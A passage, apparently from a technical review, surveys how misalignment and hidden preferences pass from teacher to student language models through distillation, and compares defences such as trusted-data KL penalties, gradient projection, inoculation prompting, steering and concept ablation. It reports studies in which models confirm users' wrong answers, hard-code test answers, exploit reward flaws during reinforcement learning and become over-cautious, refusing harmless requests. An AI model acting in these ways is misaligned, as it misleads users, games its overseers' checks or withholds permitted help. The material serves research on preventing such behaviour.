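| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia models of one size, and the last covers transfer between Pythia and OLMo, a different model family. Transfer between different models happens but is usually very weak. The medians leave out the less successful students, so a typical student gained even less. There were exceptions, including one student that gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights and data order. The contrast was smaller within OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same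 model and 2.5 when both the weights and the data differed.

The two accounts are therefore mostly compatible. The theorem shows that shared weights are enough for transfer, but not that they are necessary. A steering vector can also affect different models in partly similar ways, so another model might be able to learn from some of its effect on the numbers. Tang and colleagues found that one possible carrier is how often the teacher uses each number. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

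The accounts differ on whether transfer depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues concluded that it requires an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and low-rank training, which changes a model through a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also attributes transfer to low-rank training. Tang and colleagues got transfer without either, although the simpler optimiser needed a much higher learning rate. Their result seems to refute the claim that these conditions are strictly necessary, but they may still matter in practice for larger models.

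Traits also pass more easily between different models when the data is richer than numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered many subjects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows traits through successive generations of models, does not settle whether transfer between models usually fails because of the numbers or because of the trait.

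Tang and colleagues also trained students on text the students had written themselves, using the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The students acquired the preference in every condition, and those that were copies of the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. But the preference is visible in the teacher's probabilities even when the text never mentions a bear, because the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability as the next word than most models would. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison between student and teacher probabilities, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none occurred from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

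A developer who tests a student for one trait could still miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. The students often gained a stronger preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite than for the favourite itself.

### Learning from a misaligned teacher

Askin and colleagues studied the transfer of bad conduct rather than harmless preferences. Their data formed a grid of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Each of the 12 cells had 4,100 training prompts, each with a good and a bad answer, and 400 test prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if an AI judge rated it coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

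They first fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the bad answers from one cell and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to other domains than to other tasks. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Misalignment did spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling people what to do.

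Summaries also offer fewer opportunities for harm, which could explain part of this pattern. The researchers therefore built an artificial language that let them vary task similarity and domain similarity separately, and task similarity again mattered more. In another test with artificial tasks, misalignment spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well. If that also holds for ordinary language, violations attached to a model's strongest skills could spread the furthest, which would be a problem for anyone training a model to copy experts. But the test covered only six tasks and a very small model.

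Next, they used the misaligned models as teachers. Each student started from the same weights that its teacher had before the bad fine-tuning. The researchers trained it on 240 prompts from 29 domains in three ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates text the teacher has written.
- In off-policy distillation, the student also reads the teacher's text, but learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token.
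- In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text, and the teacher supplies only the probability of each token the student chose.

For the first two methods, an AI judge removed any answers that weren't clearly safe. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers across the whole grid, averaged over teachers from all 12 cells.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
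| Misaligned teacher | 52.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 |
| Student, supervised fine-tuning | 29.8 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 39.9 | 36.0 | 39.7 |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 41.2 | 36.5 | 38.9 |

The on-policy result is the most surprising, because the student never trains on text its teacher generated. Training minimises the average of log s(x) − log t(x) over the student's own tokens, where s and t are the probabilities that student and teacher give to token x. Suppose that for a mild illness the student recommends rest half the time and a doctor half the time, while the teacher would recommend rest 80% of the time and a doctor 20%. The difference is then log(0.5/0.8), or about −0.5, for rest and log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.9, for the doctor. Minimising the average therefore pushes the student towards recommending rest. Both answers are harmless here, but many such small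 pushes can change how the student behaves when the illness is serious.

Askin and colleagues checked whether the training had only reinforced rare bad answers that the student was already writing. They repeated the training with a judge that removed such answers before the student could learn from them, which left 80% to 85% of the text. After three rounds, the Llama students were misaligned 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it. The figures were 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo. Filtering made almost no difference, so the misalignment can't have come mainly from visibly bad text.

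### What the teacher and the data each contribute

In distillation, a student can learn one model's probabilities on text written by another, so Askin and colleagues could vary the two separately. They trained students on the probabilities of a Qwen teacher with bad conduct in medical tutoring, using text from a model with bad conduct in sports summaries. The students were misaligned 51.7% of the time on four test cells, almost the same as with the tutoring model's own text (52.8%). When the probabilities came from the sports model and the text from the tutoring model, the rate was only 12.8%. The pattern across the four cells also followed the model that provided the probabilities, whichever model had written the text.

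The choice of prompts strongly affected how much misalignment passed to the students. In a separate comparison on medical and sports tasks, Llama students were misaligned 71.5% of the time after off-policy distillation on the broad set of prompts, but only 31.8% after distillation on mathematics problems, even though there were more than six times as many mathematics examples. The original model's rate was 6.7%. The researchers suggest that mathematics offers fewer points at which a badly behaved teacher would prefer a different word.

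Even correct solutions from the mathematics dataset transmitted some misalignment. Students that learned the misaligned teacher's probabilities on these solutions had a misalignment rate of 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. A developer who wants only mathematical skill from a questionable teacher can therefore reduce the problem by restricting the data, but not eliminate it.

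These experiments measured the transfer of values more than the transfer of skill, because the teacher and student began as the same model and the teacher had little or no skill that the student lacked. The results show what a student may acquire along with a skill, but not how much of the skill it could keep after a correction.

### Restoring good conduct

This misalignment looks easy to correct. Askin and colleagues took models misaligned on one cell and fine-tuned them on good answers from another. For most combinations of cells, misalignment fell to nearly zero, whatever the original bad subject or task. Wang and colleagues had already found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored a model they had trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

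An aligned teacher reduced misalignment even when the training text was harmful. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students to match an aligned teacher's probabilities on 800 of the harmful answers that had misaligned them. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen. This suggests that a developer with a trustworthy teacher may be able to make some use of text from badly behaved authors.

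Good conduct seems to transfer more completely than bad conduct here, perhaps because all these models had extensive safety training before anyone misaligned them. A model without that training might be harder to correct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers removed that difference, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

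Correcting the spread may also leave the original violation in place. Wang and colleagues' model was still more likely to write insecure code after training on health advice than after training on secure code. Trusted examples from any convenient subject might therefore stop the spread, but removing the demonstrators' original violation will probably require examples from the task where it occurs.

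### Learning from another developer's model

The most important question for a developer who wants to learn from someone else's model is whether the student shares that model's weights. It often does, for instance when a company starts from an open-weight model and distils a specialised version of the same model into it. Then the experiments by Askin and colleagues apply directly, and screening the teacher's text offers little protection. The developer needs to test the teacher's conduct, and then the student's, on different tasks as well as different subjects.

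Hidden transfer of traits from teacher to student is probably much weaker when the two models have unrelated weights and the student sees only the teacher's text. Removing visibly bad text should then help more, although broad natural-language data can still transmit traits. The risk is higher when the student has access to the teacher's token probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed this way between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. They studied preferences for animals in small models, so their results are weak evidence of how readily deception or malice would pass between two large ones.

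A developer may not know which trait to look for. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find hidden traits by separating them from skills. They have one teacher produce a dataset for each of several tasks, then train a separate copy of the student on each dataset. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy by a similar amount, while each skill should change some copies much more than others.

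Suppose three copies move 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units in the direction of the trait and 2, 5 and 8 units in the direction of a skill. The average change is five times larger for the skill. But the variance is 0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill. The method, STIFLE, does this for all directions at once by multiplying the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The developer can then exaggerate the resulting direction to see what it does, and remove it if it is harmful.

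In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, STIFLE recovered animal preferences that had not been specified in advance. Removing them had almost no effect on the student's performance on its tasks. This is one of the more direct demonstrations that skill and an unwanted trait can be separated inside a model. But a preference for owls contributes nothing to writing code, and Egan and colleagues' proof assumes that the strength of the trait is unrelated to how much each dataset uses the skill. If a violation helps accomplish the task, as with the couriers' use of route C, it would tend to be stronger in datasets that use the skill more, and the method could remove some of the skill along with the violation.

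## Protecting values with a small trusted dataset during fine-tuning

Developers often want to add a skill to a model that already behaves well, but the new training can damage the good behaviour. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) taught the chat model Llama-3-8B three harmless tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. The model followed 5.8% of a set of harmful requests before this training and between 19.6% and 52.1% after it, depending on the order of the tasks.

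One safeguard is to include a small trusted dataset in fine-tuning to preserve the model's conduct. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this in *Selective Generalization* (July 2025). They trained the model on task data and trusted data, then scored it on the task, on related abilities that the task should improve, and on its conduct on other subjects. The trusted set was less than a quarter the size of the task data and did not cover every context in which bad conduct might appear, since a developer with trusted examples for every context would hardly need a special method.

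### Five ways to use the trusted set

In the table, CE is the behavioural cloning loss on the example replies. The constants λ and β set how much the trusted data counts.

| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Mixing | CE on T and A together |
| Up-weighting | CE(T) + λ CE(A) |
| KL penalty | CE(T) + β × average KL(new model ‖ original model) on A |
| Representation constraint | CE(T) + β × average squared change in internal activations on A |
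| Gradient projection | CE(T), using only steps that leave CE(A) unchanged |

Mixing and up-weighting train the model to write the trusted replies. The KL penalty and the representation constraint penalise the fine-tuned model for differing from the original on the trusted data, so they depend on the original already behaving well.

Suppose the original model begins its answer to a trusted prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time, and the trusted reply begins with "Certainly". Mixing pushes the probability of "Certainly" towards 100%, which changes the model's wording but not its conduct. The KL penalty is zero at the original probabilities and has an effect only once task training moves the model away from them.

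Unlike the penalty that made the couriers slow, this one applies only to trusted prompts, so the model's behavior on the task itself can change as much as necessary.

Azarbal and colleagues also tried DPO and two methods that restrict which weight changes fine-tuning can make, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA. Developers can apply Safe LoRA after training, but it performed poorly. O-LoRA did so badly that they left it out of their plots.

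### Gradient projection in two dimensions

A gradient records how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If g_T is the gradient on the task data and g_A the gradient on the trusted data, projection replaces g_T with

g_T − (g_T · g_A / |g_A|²) g_A.

Take a model with two weights, g_T = (4, 2) and g_A = (−1, 1). Then g_T · g_A is −2 and |g_A|² is 2, so the projected gradient is (4, 2) + (−1, 1) = (3, 3). With a step size of 0.1, the estimated effects are:

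| | Change in weights | Change in task loss | Change in trusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | (−0.4, −0.2) | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Projected step | (−0.3, −0.3) | −1.8 | 0 |

The model makes a tenth less progress on the task and stops getting worse on the trusted data. But if g_T were (4, −4), exactly opposite to g_A, the projected gradient would be (0, 0) and the model would learn nothing. Projection therefore works best when the skill and the norm depend on largely separate changes to the weights.

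Projection also can't reverse increases in the trusted loss. It keeps that loss only approximately constant at each step, and small errors can add up over thousands of steps. A KL penalty, by contrast, grows as the model drifts and pulls it back.

### Keeping bad medical advice from spreading

In the first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Without protection, this training causes emergent misalignment. They wanted a model that gave bad advice on medical questions and behaved well on everything else. The bad medical advice stands in for behaviour that is useful in one role and harmful elsewhere, and they give the example of a modest amount of power-seeking in a model that manages workers. The trusted set had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies.

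Mixing in these examples slightly lowered the model's alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight raised it, but the model then learned less of the task. Every method traded alignment against learning the task, and the KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Training longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further. Azarbal and colleagues report that other researchers, working independently with the same medical data, also found the KL penalty better than mixing.

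Mixing failed because the model overfitted the trusted set. It can learn to reproduce 300 replies while its behaviour on other prompts gets worse, and once it has learned them well, they correct it very little. The quality of the replies probably mattered too, since they came from an existing preference dataset and some were good only compared with a worse alternative. The KL penalty depends much less on how good the replies are. It also constrains the probability of every possible next word, which is hard to satisfy without staying close to the original model in general.

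This test may overstate how well the KL penalty works. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a method which simply stops the model from generalizing will do well when the task is supposed to stay narrow. In their own comparison, the wanted trait also had to generalize, and the KL penalty did worst overall.

### Learning arithmetic without learning to flatter

The second experiment is closer to the two-source problem because the skill is worth having. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer for the model to confirm, as in the arithmetic data that Wichers and colleagues used. The proposed answers were always correct, so no example showed sycophancy.

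The model got better at these problems and at finding remainders, which the problems involve but the dataset never mentions. It also began to confirm wrong answers to questions that it could answer correctly when asked directly. This happened with questions about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine, though more often in mathematics.

The trusted set showed an assistant correcting users who were wrong about capital cities. Here, gradient projection gave the best combination of skill and honesty, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. Results varied widely across six repeated runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Safe LoRA did poorly again. It relies on the difference between a model's weights before and after its training as an assistant, and Azarbal and colleagues suspect that this difference captures a tendency to refuse harmful requests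 but not a tendency to contradict users.

When the researchers varied the subject of the trusted examples, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on greatest-common-divisor problems. Any gains the better methods made from the capital-city examples were presumably mostly on subjects other than greatest common divisors.

### A toy model of forgetting

To study this more closely, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma an artificial rule. Each prompt contained a point on a plane and a word from one of seven categories, such as animals, foods, positive emotions or random strings. The model had to name a colour that depended on where the point lay. It learned the rule perfectly, including for new words and points.

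The model was then trained on nine positive-emotion words with the colours swapped, while the rule for all other words stayed the same. It learned the swap but also applied it to the other categories, where its accuracy fell to zero.

Adding a single word from another category, with 20 points, usually taught the model the right colours for that word, but it still got other words in the same category wrong. Similarly, the medical model could learn its trusted replies without behaving well elsewhere. With five words from one category, accuracy rose for the rest of that category and often for categories that had no trusted examples. The researchers call this spillover.

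Random strings recovered most easily, and even one of them restored much of the lost accuracy on the others. Negative emotions were the hardest to restore, and adding them rarely helped other categories. A norm may therefore be hardest to protect in situations that resemble the new training data, which would also explain why sycophancy about divisors needed trusted examples about divisors. Random strings are less clear evidence for this, because they had their own colour rule from the beginning and the model may already have treated them as a separate case.

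### How much trusted data, and what kind

Mixing in different examples can work much better. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. Adding about 270 ordinary, harmless conversations on many subjects, equal to 5% of the 5,400 examples, cut misalignment on general questions by 78–95%. The model still learned the bad behaviour in its original subject.

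Azarbal and colleagues used about that many trusted examples. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different thresholds for misalignment, but variety seems to explain part of the gap. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they used a larger and more diverse safety dataset.

Kaczér and colleagues also found a way to choose better examples. They scored each candidate by how much higher its average loss was under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned model, as a fraction of the aligned model's loss. For example, an average loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model give a score of 0.5. They removed refusals, which often scored highest but made the model less coherent. The top remaining examples reduced misalignment by 94% on average. They worked even on insecure code, although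 the misaligned models used for that selection had trained only on the three kinds of bad advice. A 5% share of such examples was less effective in a 32-billion-parameter model.

Applying a KL penalty to the task data instead of a trusted set can stop the model from learning the task. In one experiment, the task was arithmetic with the symbols swapped, so that + meant multiply and × meant add. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, but adding the KL penalty left accuracy at zero because it discouraged the answers the model had to learn. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so the problem may be limited to tasks that contradict what the model already knows.

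Very few examples can be enough to preserve behavior a model has recently learned. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then on a mix of 90% school mathematics and 10% harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mix, the model answered 76.7% of harmful requests. A method that also trained the model to match its earlier outputs on 250 of the safety examples cut this to 2.3%, and using only 50 examples cut it to 3.5%.

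Gradient projection was less reliable in these tests. Alssum and colleagues used a version that alters a training step only when the step would increase the trusted loss. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics data, the model answered 0.9% of harmful requests, but when harmful examples were added to that data, it answered 16.6%. They attribute the increase to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the trusted data. Projection removes only the part of a harmful update that lies along the trusted gradient, and the rest can still teach the model to comply.

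### Copying the trusted replies or preserving the original model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested two ways of using the same 500 trusted examples, which comprised 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful replies. One method trained the model on the replies, as in mixing. The other penalised the squared difference between the model's raw scores for each possible word and the original model's scores, which works much like a KL penalty. The table shows averages over three task orders.

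| Training | Mistral: harmful requests followed | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests followed | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Task data only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Plus trusted replies | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Plus original model's scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Plus both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

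Matching the original model works well for Llama, which was fairly safe to begin with, but it preserves most of Mistral's bad behavior. A developer who wants to improve on the original model's values must therefore train on the trusted replies. This training had a much larger effect here than in the medical experiment, probably because the test requests closely resembled those in the trusted dataset.

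However, the models became too cautious. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusals rose from 13.0% to 66.4% when it trained on the trusted replies. Scores on code, summaries and science questions barely differed between methods, so a developer who tested only the new skills would have missed the excessive caution. In a version that combined both signals, making half of the trusted examples harmless requests lowered refusals on the harder set by 11 to 15 points, but the models also complied with harmful requests slightly more often.

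The internal measurements are also evidence against treating stable representations as a goal in themselves. In Mistral, the direction associated with refusal barely changed when training matched the original scores (cosine similarity 0.98). It changed more when training used the trusted replies (0.72), yet that model was by far the safer one.

What a model learns from trusted examples can also depend on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they should follow, before any fine-tuning on conduct, in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Two models with identical fine-tuning data could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. Training on such documents might resolve the ambiguity of a small trusted set with less effort than collecting examples for every context.

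### Changing where the constraint applies

Several methods are designed to interfere less with the skill. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a KL penalty mainly to the words that matter for safety, not to whole answers. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) drops the task examples with the largest gradients, and reports that this preserves both safety and task performance better. A developer who adds safety training to a skilled model has the opposite problem of preserving the skill. For this case, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) projects the safety gradients away from those of a few small datasets that represent general abilities.

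Projection can even work without trusted data. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model as usual and find the strongest single direction of change in each weight matrix. They then discard that model and train again from the start, removing this direction from every gradient.

The GRASP method assumes that an unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a complex skill pushes them in many directions. Suppose each of 100 examples pushes the weights one unit towards a political slant and two units towards financial skill, with the skill divided evenly among ten directions. The slant adds up to 100 units in one direction, while the skill adds up to only 20 in each of its ten, so the slant is the strongest direction even though the skill accounts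 for more of the total change.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested almost exactly this case, using right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Ordinary fine-tuning also moved the model's views on unrelated political subjects to the right. GRASP more than halved this shift and produced more substantive financial advice than the other methods. GRASP also eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code and reduced that caused by bad medical advice about fivefold.

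If the skill is simple or the trait is weak, the strongest direction may be the skill, and GRASP would then remove what the developer wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it.

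## Requesting the bad behaviour in training so that it does not become a default

Inoculation prompting changes neither the demonstrations nor the way a model's weights are allowed to move. The developer keeps the replies of skilled but badly behaved demonstrators and adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title. It has four steps:

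1. Write an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post".
2. Add it to every training prompt and leave the replies unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

Training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions are wrong. Suppose a model would insult the user in 2% of replies to an ordinary prompt, but in 80% if the prompt included an instruction to be mean. When a training reply contains an insult, the pressure to raise the model's score for insults is proportional to one minus their current probability. That is 0.98 without the instruction and 0.20 with it, so the instruction removes about four-fifths of the initial pressure to become ruder. The instruction doesn't help the model predict a good argument, so training still pushes it to argue well.

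Labelled pretraining text also links behaviour to words in the prompt, but the model has to learn what each label means by comparing good text with bad. An inoculation instruction uses words the model already understands, and developers can add the same instruction to every example without sorting the data first.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the effect on any trait, good or bad, as it shows under ordinary prompts:

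change in the trait = k × (level in the training replies − level the instruction elicits before training).

The factor k measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. In 32 measurements, k was usually close to 1. Suppose the training replies score 40 out of 100 for toxicity, and the untrained model scores 5 without the instruction and 30 with it. If k = 1, training with the instruction adds 10 points to the model's score on prompts without it, while ordinary training would add 35. If the instruction instead raised the untrained model's score to 50, training should make the model less toxic, because the training replies would be milder than those it already gave with the instruction.

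The formula also predicts when the method will keep the model from learning the skill. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to be brief while it trained on replies that were playful and brief. It learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. In another, it was instructed to be playful while it trained on replies that were empathetic and playful. It learned neither trait, apparently because playful replies tend to be empathetic anyway. The courier example has the same problem, since a model asked to drive illegally will probably also drive fast, which leaves it less to learn about speed from training.

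### Persuasive replies without the abuse

The Reddit experiment is the closest match to the two-source problem. Its 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies scored an average of 5.8 out of 10 for persuasiveness and 0.36 out of 1 for harassment. The learner was Qwen-2-7B, a base model.

Wichers and colleagues tried five instructions, four of which reduced harassment more than a simpler method that trains on plain prompts and adds a safety instruction only when the model is used. Strongly worded instructions worked better than mild ones. The fifth instruction, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not work, perhaps because the model had little information about what such a reply looks like. The working instructions did not reduce the persuasiveness scores given by the AI judge. The inoculated model was also less abusive than an ordinary fine-tuned one when someone explicitly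 asked it to be mean.

A later test with larger models was much less encouraging. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) fine-tuned three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on the same kind of data. Persuasiveness fell sharply in every version, with or without inoculation, so the test can't show whether inoculation protects the skill. The likely reason is that these models already argued better than the Reddit users they were copying. The skilled set has to show more skill than the learner already has, and such examples of persuasive writing may now be hard to find.

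The effect on harassment was uneven too. With a newer form of inoculation that adds some clean examples, the harassment score fell from 0.25 to 0.18 in Qwen and from 0.23 to 0.20 in Gemma, but rose from 0.09 to 0.20 in OLMo. The evidence that inoculation can separate persuasion from abuse therefore comes mainly from one small model.

### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues' other three experiments are less like the two-source problem, but they show the effect of an instruction more clearly. When every training solution hard-coded the answer to a visible test, training with two of the four instructions left Qwen-2-7B writing correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it learned the syntax without learning to cheat.

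When the model was trained on arithmetic data in which the user is always right, most instructions to assume that the user was right made it less likely to confirm wrong answers later, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the kind of problem it had trained on. The wording mattered a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The instruction also has to name the fault it is meant to prevent, since instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but mostly left the false agreement unchanged or made it worse.

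The last experiment used restaurant reviews with ratings from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned the ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. The best instruction, which stated the pattern, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambience did much worse.

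A developer can compare instructions before training by checking how strongly each one elicits the bad behaviour. The correlation between this strength and how well the instruction later inoculated the model was 0.57 for test-gaming in Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.90 for the reviews. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation, so the check is better at eliminating poor instructions than at finding the best one. It failed for Qwen-2-7B on code, where some instructions worked even though none had made the model cheat before training.

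Inoculation also requires the developer to know the bad behaviour in advance. Preliminary tests suggested that its effect weakens with longer training on the Reddit and coding data. Inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

### Other behaviours, and use in production

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals fairly often but almost never answered in Spanish. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones had the instruction. The trained model answered in French. A developer with two sources could similarly add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the skilled demonstrators' examples and leave the trusted demonstrators'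 examples unchanged.

They also tested whether the meaning of the instruction matters. They first taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. A similar test with a character who writes in capitals worked less well.

Using the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code. But the models still wrote insecure code, because the instruction accounted for the general malice that the data seemed to imply but not for the specific violation.

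MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tried the method in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored and became more broadly misaligned as a result. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90%. Riché and colleagues point out that it did so even though the models still learned the exploits. Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

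In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training replies, so an instruction that permits cheating can lead it to cheat more during training. One remedy is to generate the replies under an instruction not to cheat, then train on them under an instruction that permits cheating.

### Adding a few clean examples

Inoculating every example leaves no demonstration of the skill under an ordinary prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of clean examples helps with this. In its main experiments, 5% of the examples showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These had varied, ordinary prompts and were sampled often enough to make up a quarter of training. The rest showed both traits and carried the inoculation instruction.

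In all six pairs of traits, this led to less of the unwanted trait than inoculating everything did. On average, it also kept more of the wanted trait, nearly as much as training on 20 times as many clean examples alone. Even a 1% clean set was useful when its examples were repeated. Sorting bad examples into the clean set brought the unwanted trait back, but leaving clean examples among the inoculated ones did little harm.

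The clean set resembles a trusted set, with the important difference that Dymkiewicz and colleagues' clean examples showed the skill. In one test, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals. When they replaced the clean French replies with replies that showed neither trait, the model still avoided capitals but hardly used French. The trusted set therefore has to include some fast legal runs, as with DexDICE.

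### Supplying the trait with a vector

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the instruction with a change to the model's activations. As in the Thomson edit, a vector v comes from a difference in average activations, here between replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite. During training, the developer adds this vector to the activations h at one layer, giving h + εv, where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding it.

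Suppose the training replies contain three units of malice and the model starts at zero. Ordinary training adds three. If the vector already supplies three, training adds nothing, and if it supplies five, training subtracts two. Once the vector is removed, the model in that last case is less malicious than it was at the start.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found evidence of this difference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious replies and measured which way training pushed the activations along the malice direction. Training with steering pushed them away from malice, while training with an instruction produced a push close to zero. In a model that was already highly malicious, further training with steering left the malice score 61 points lower than training without a defence. Instructions drawn at random from a set of three changed the score by only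 0.7 points, though a single fixed instruction did somewhat better in a milder case.

Both methods can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues put all the malicious replies in capital letters and looked for settings that still let the model learn about half of the capitals. At these settings, the malice score fell from 92 without a defence to 32 with instructions and 38 with steering. Stronger settings almost eliminated the malice but also blocked the capitals. If the capitals stand for a skill, the developer has to give up much of that skill to remove most of the malice.

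### Removing the concept instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), does what looks like the opposite. The developer fine-tunes the model once and finds the directions in which its activations changed most, or uses a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions. People then read the texts that activate each direction most and pick out the ones that represent unwanted concepts. In a second training run from the original model, the activations h become

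h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted concepts. If h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Training can then neither use nor adjust anything along the first coordinate. The model runs normally afterwards.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that concept ablation cut the misalignment caused by insecure code 18-fold in a Qwen model and 6-fold in a Mistral model, though both could still write insecure code. The method needs no examples of good conduct, but it needs directions that people can interpret. The model may also get around the ablation by using other directions.

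Adding a direction and removing it both help, possibly because zero isn't a neutral value. If a model's usual activation along a malicious direction is −2, setting it to zero moves the model towards malice, just as steering does. Ablation changes the activations and also blocks the training signal along those directions, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. In one model, changing the activations alone worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, it achieved nothing, while blocking the training signal recovered most of the benefit. Ablation therefore seems to work partly as steering in some models and differently in others.

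### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues use an "inoculation adapter", a small set of weights added to the model, to supply the bad trait during training. They first train this adapter on text that shows only the bad trait. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the data that shows both the bad trait and the desired one. Because the first adapter already supplies the bad trait, there is little pressure on the second to learn it. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

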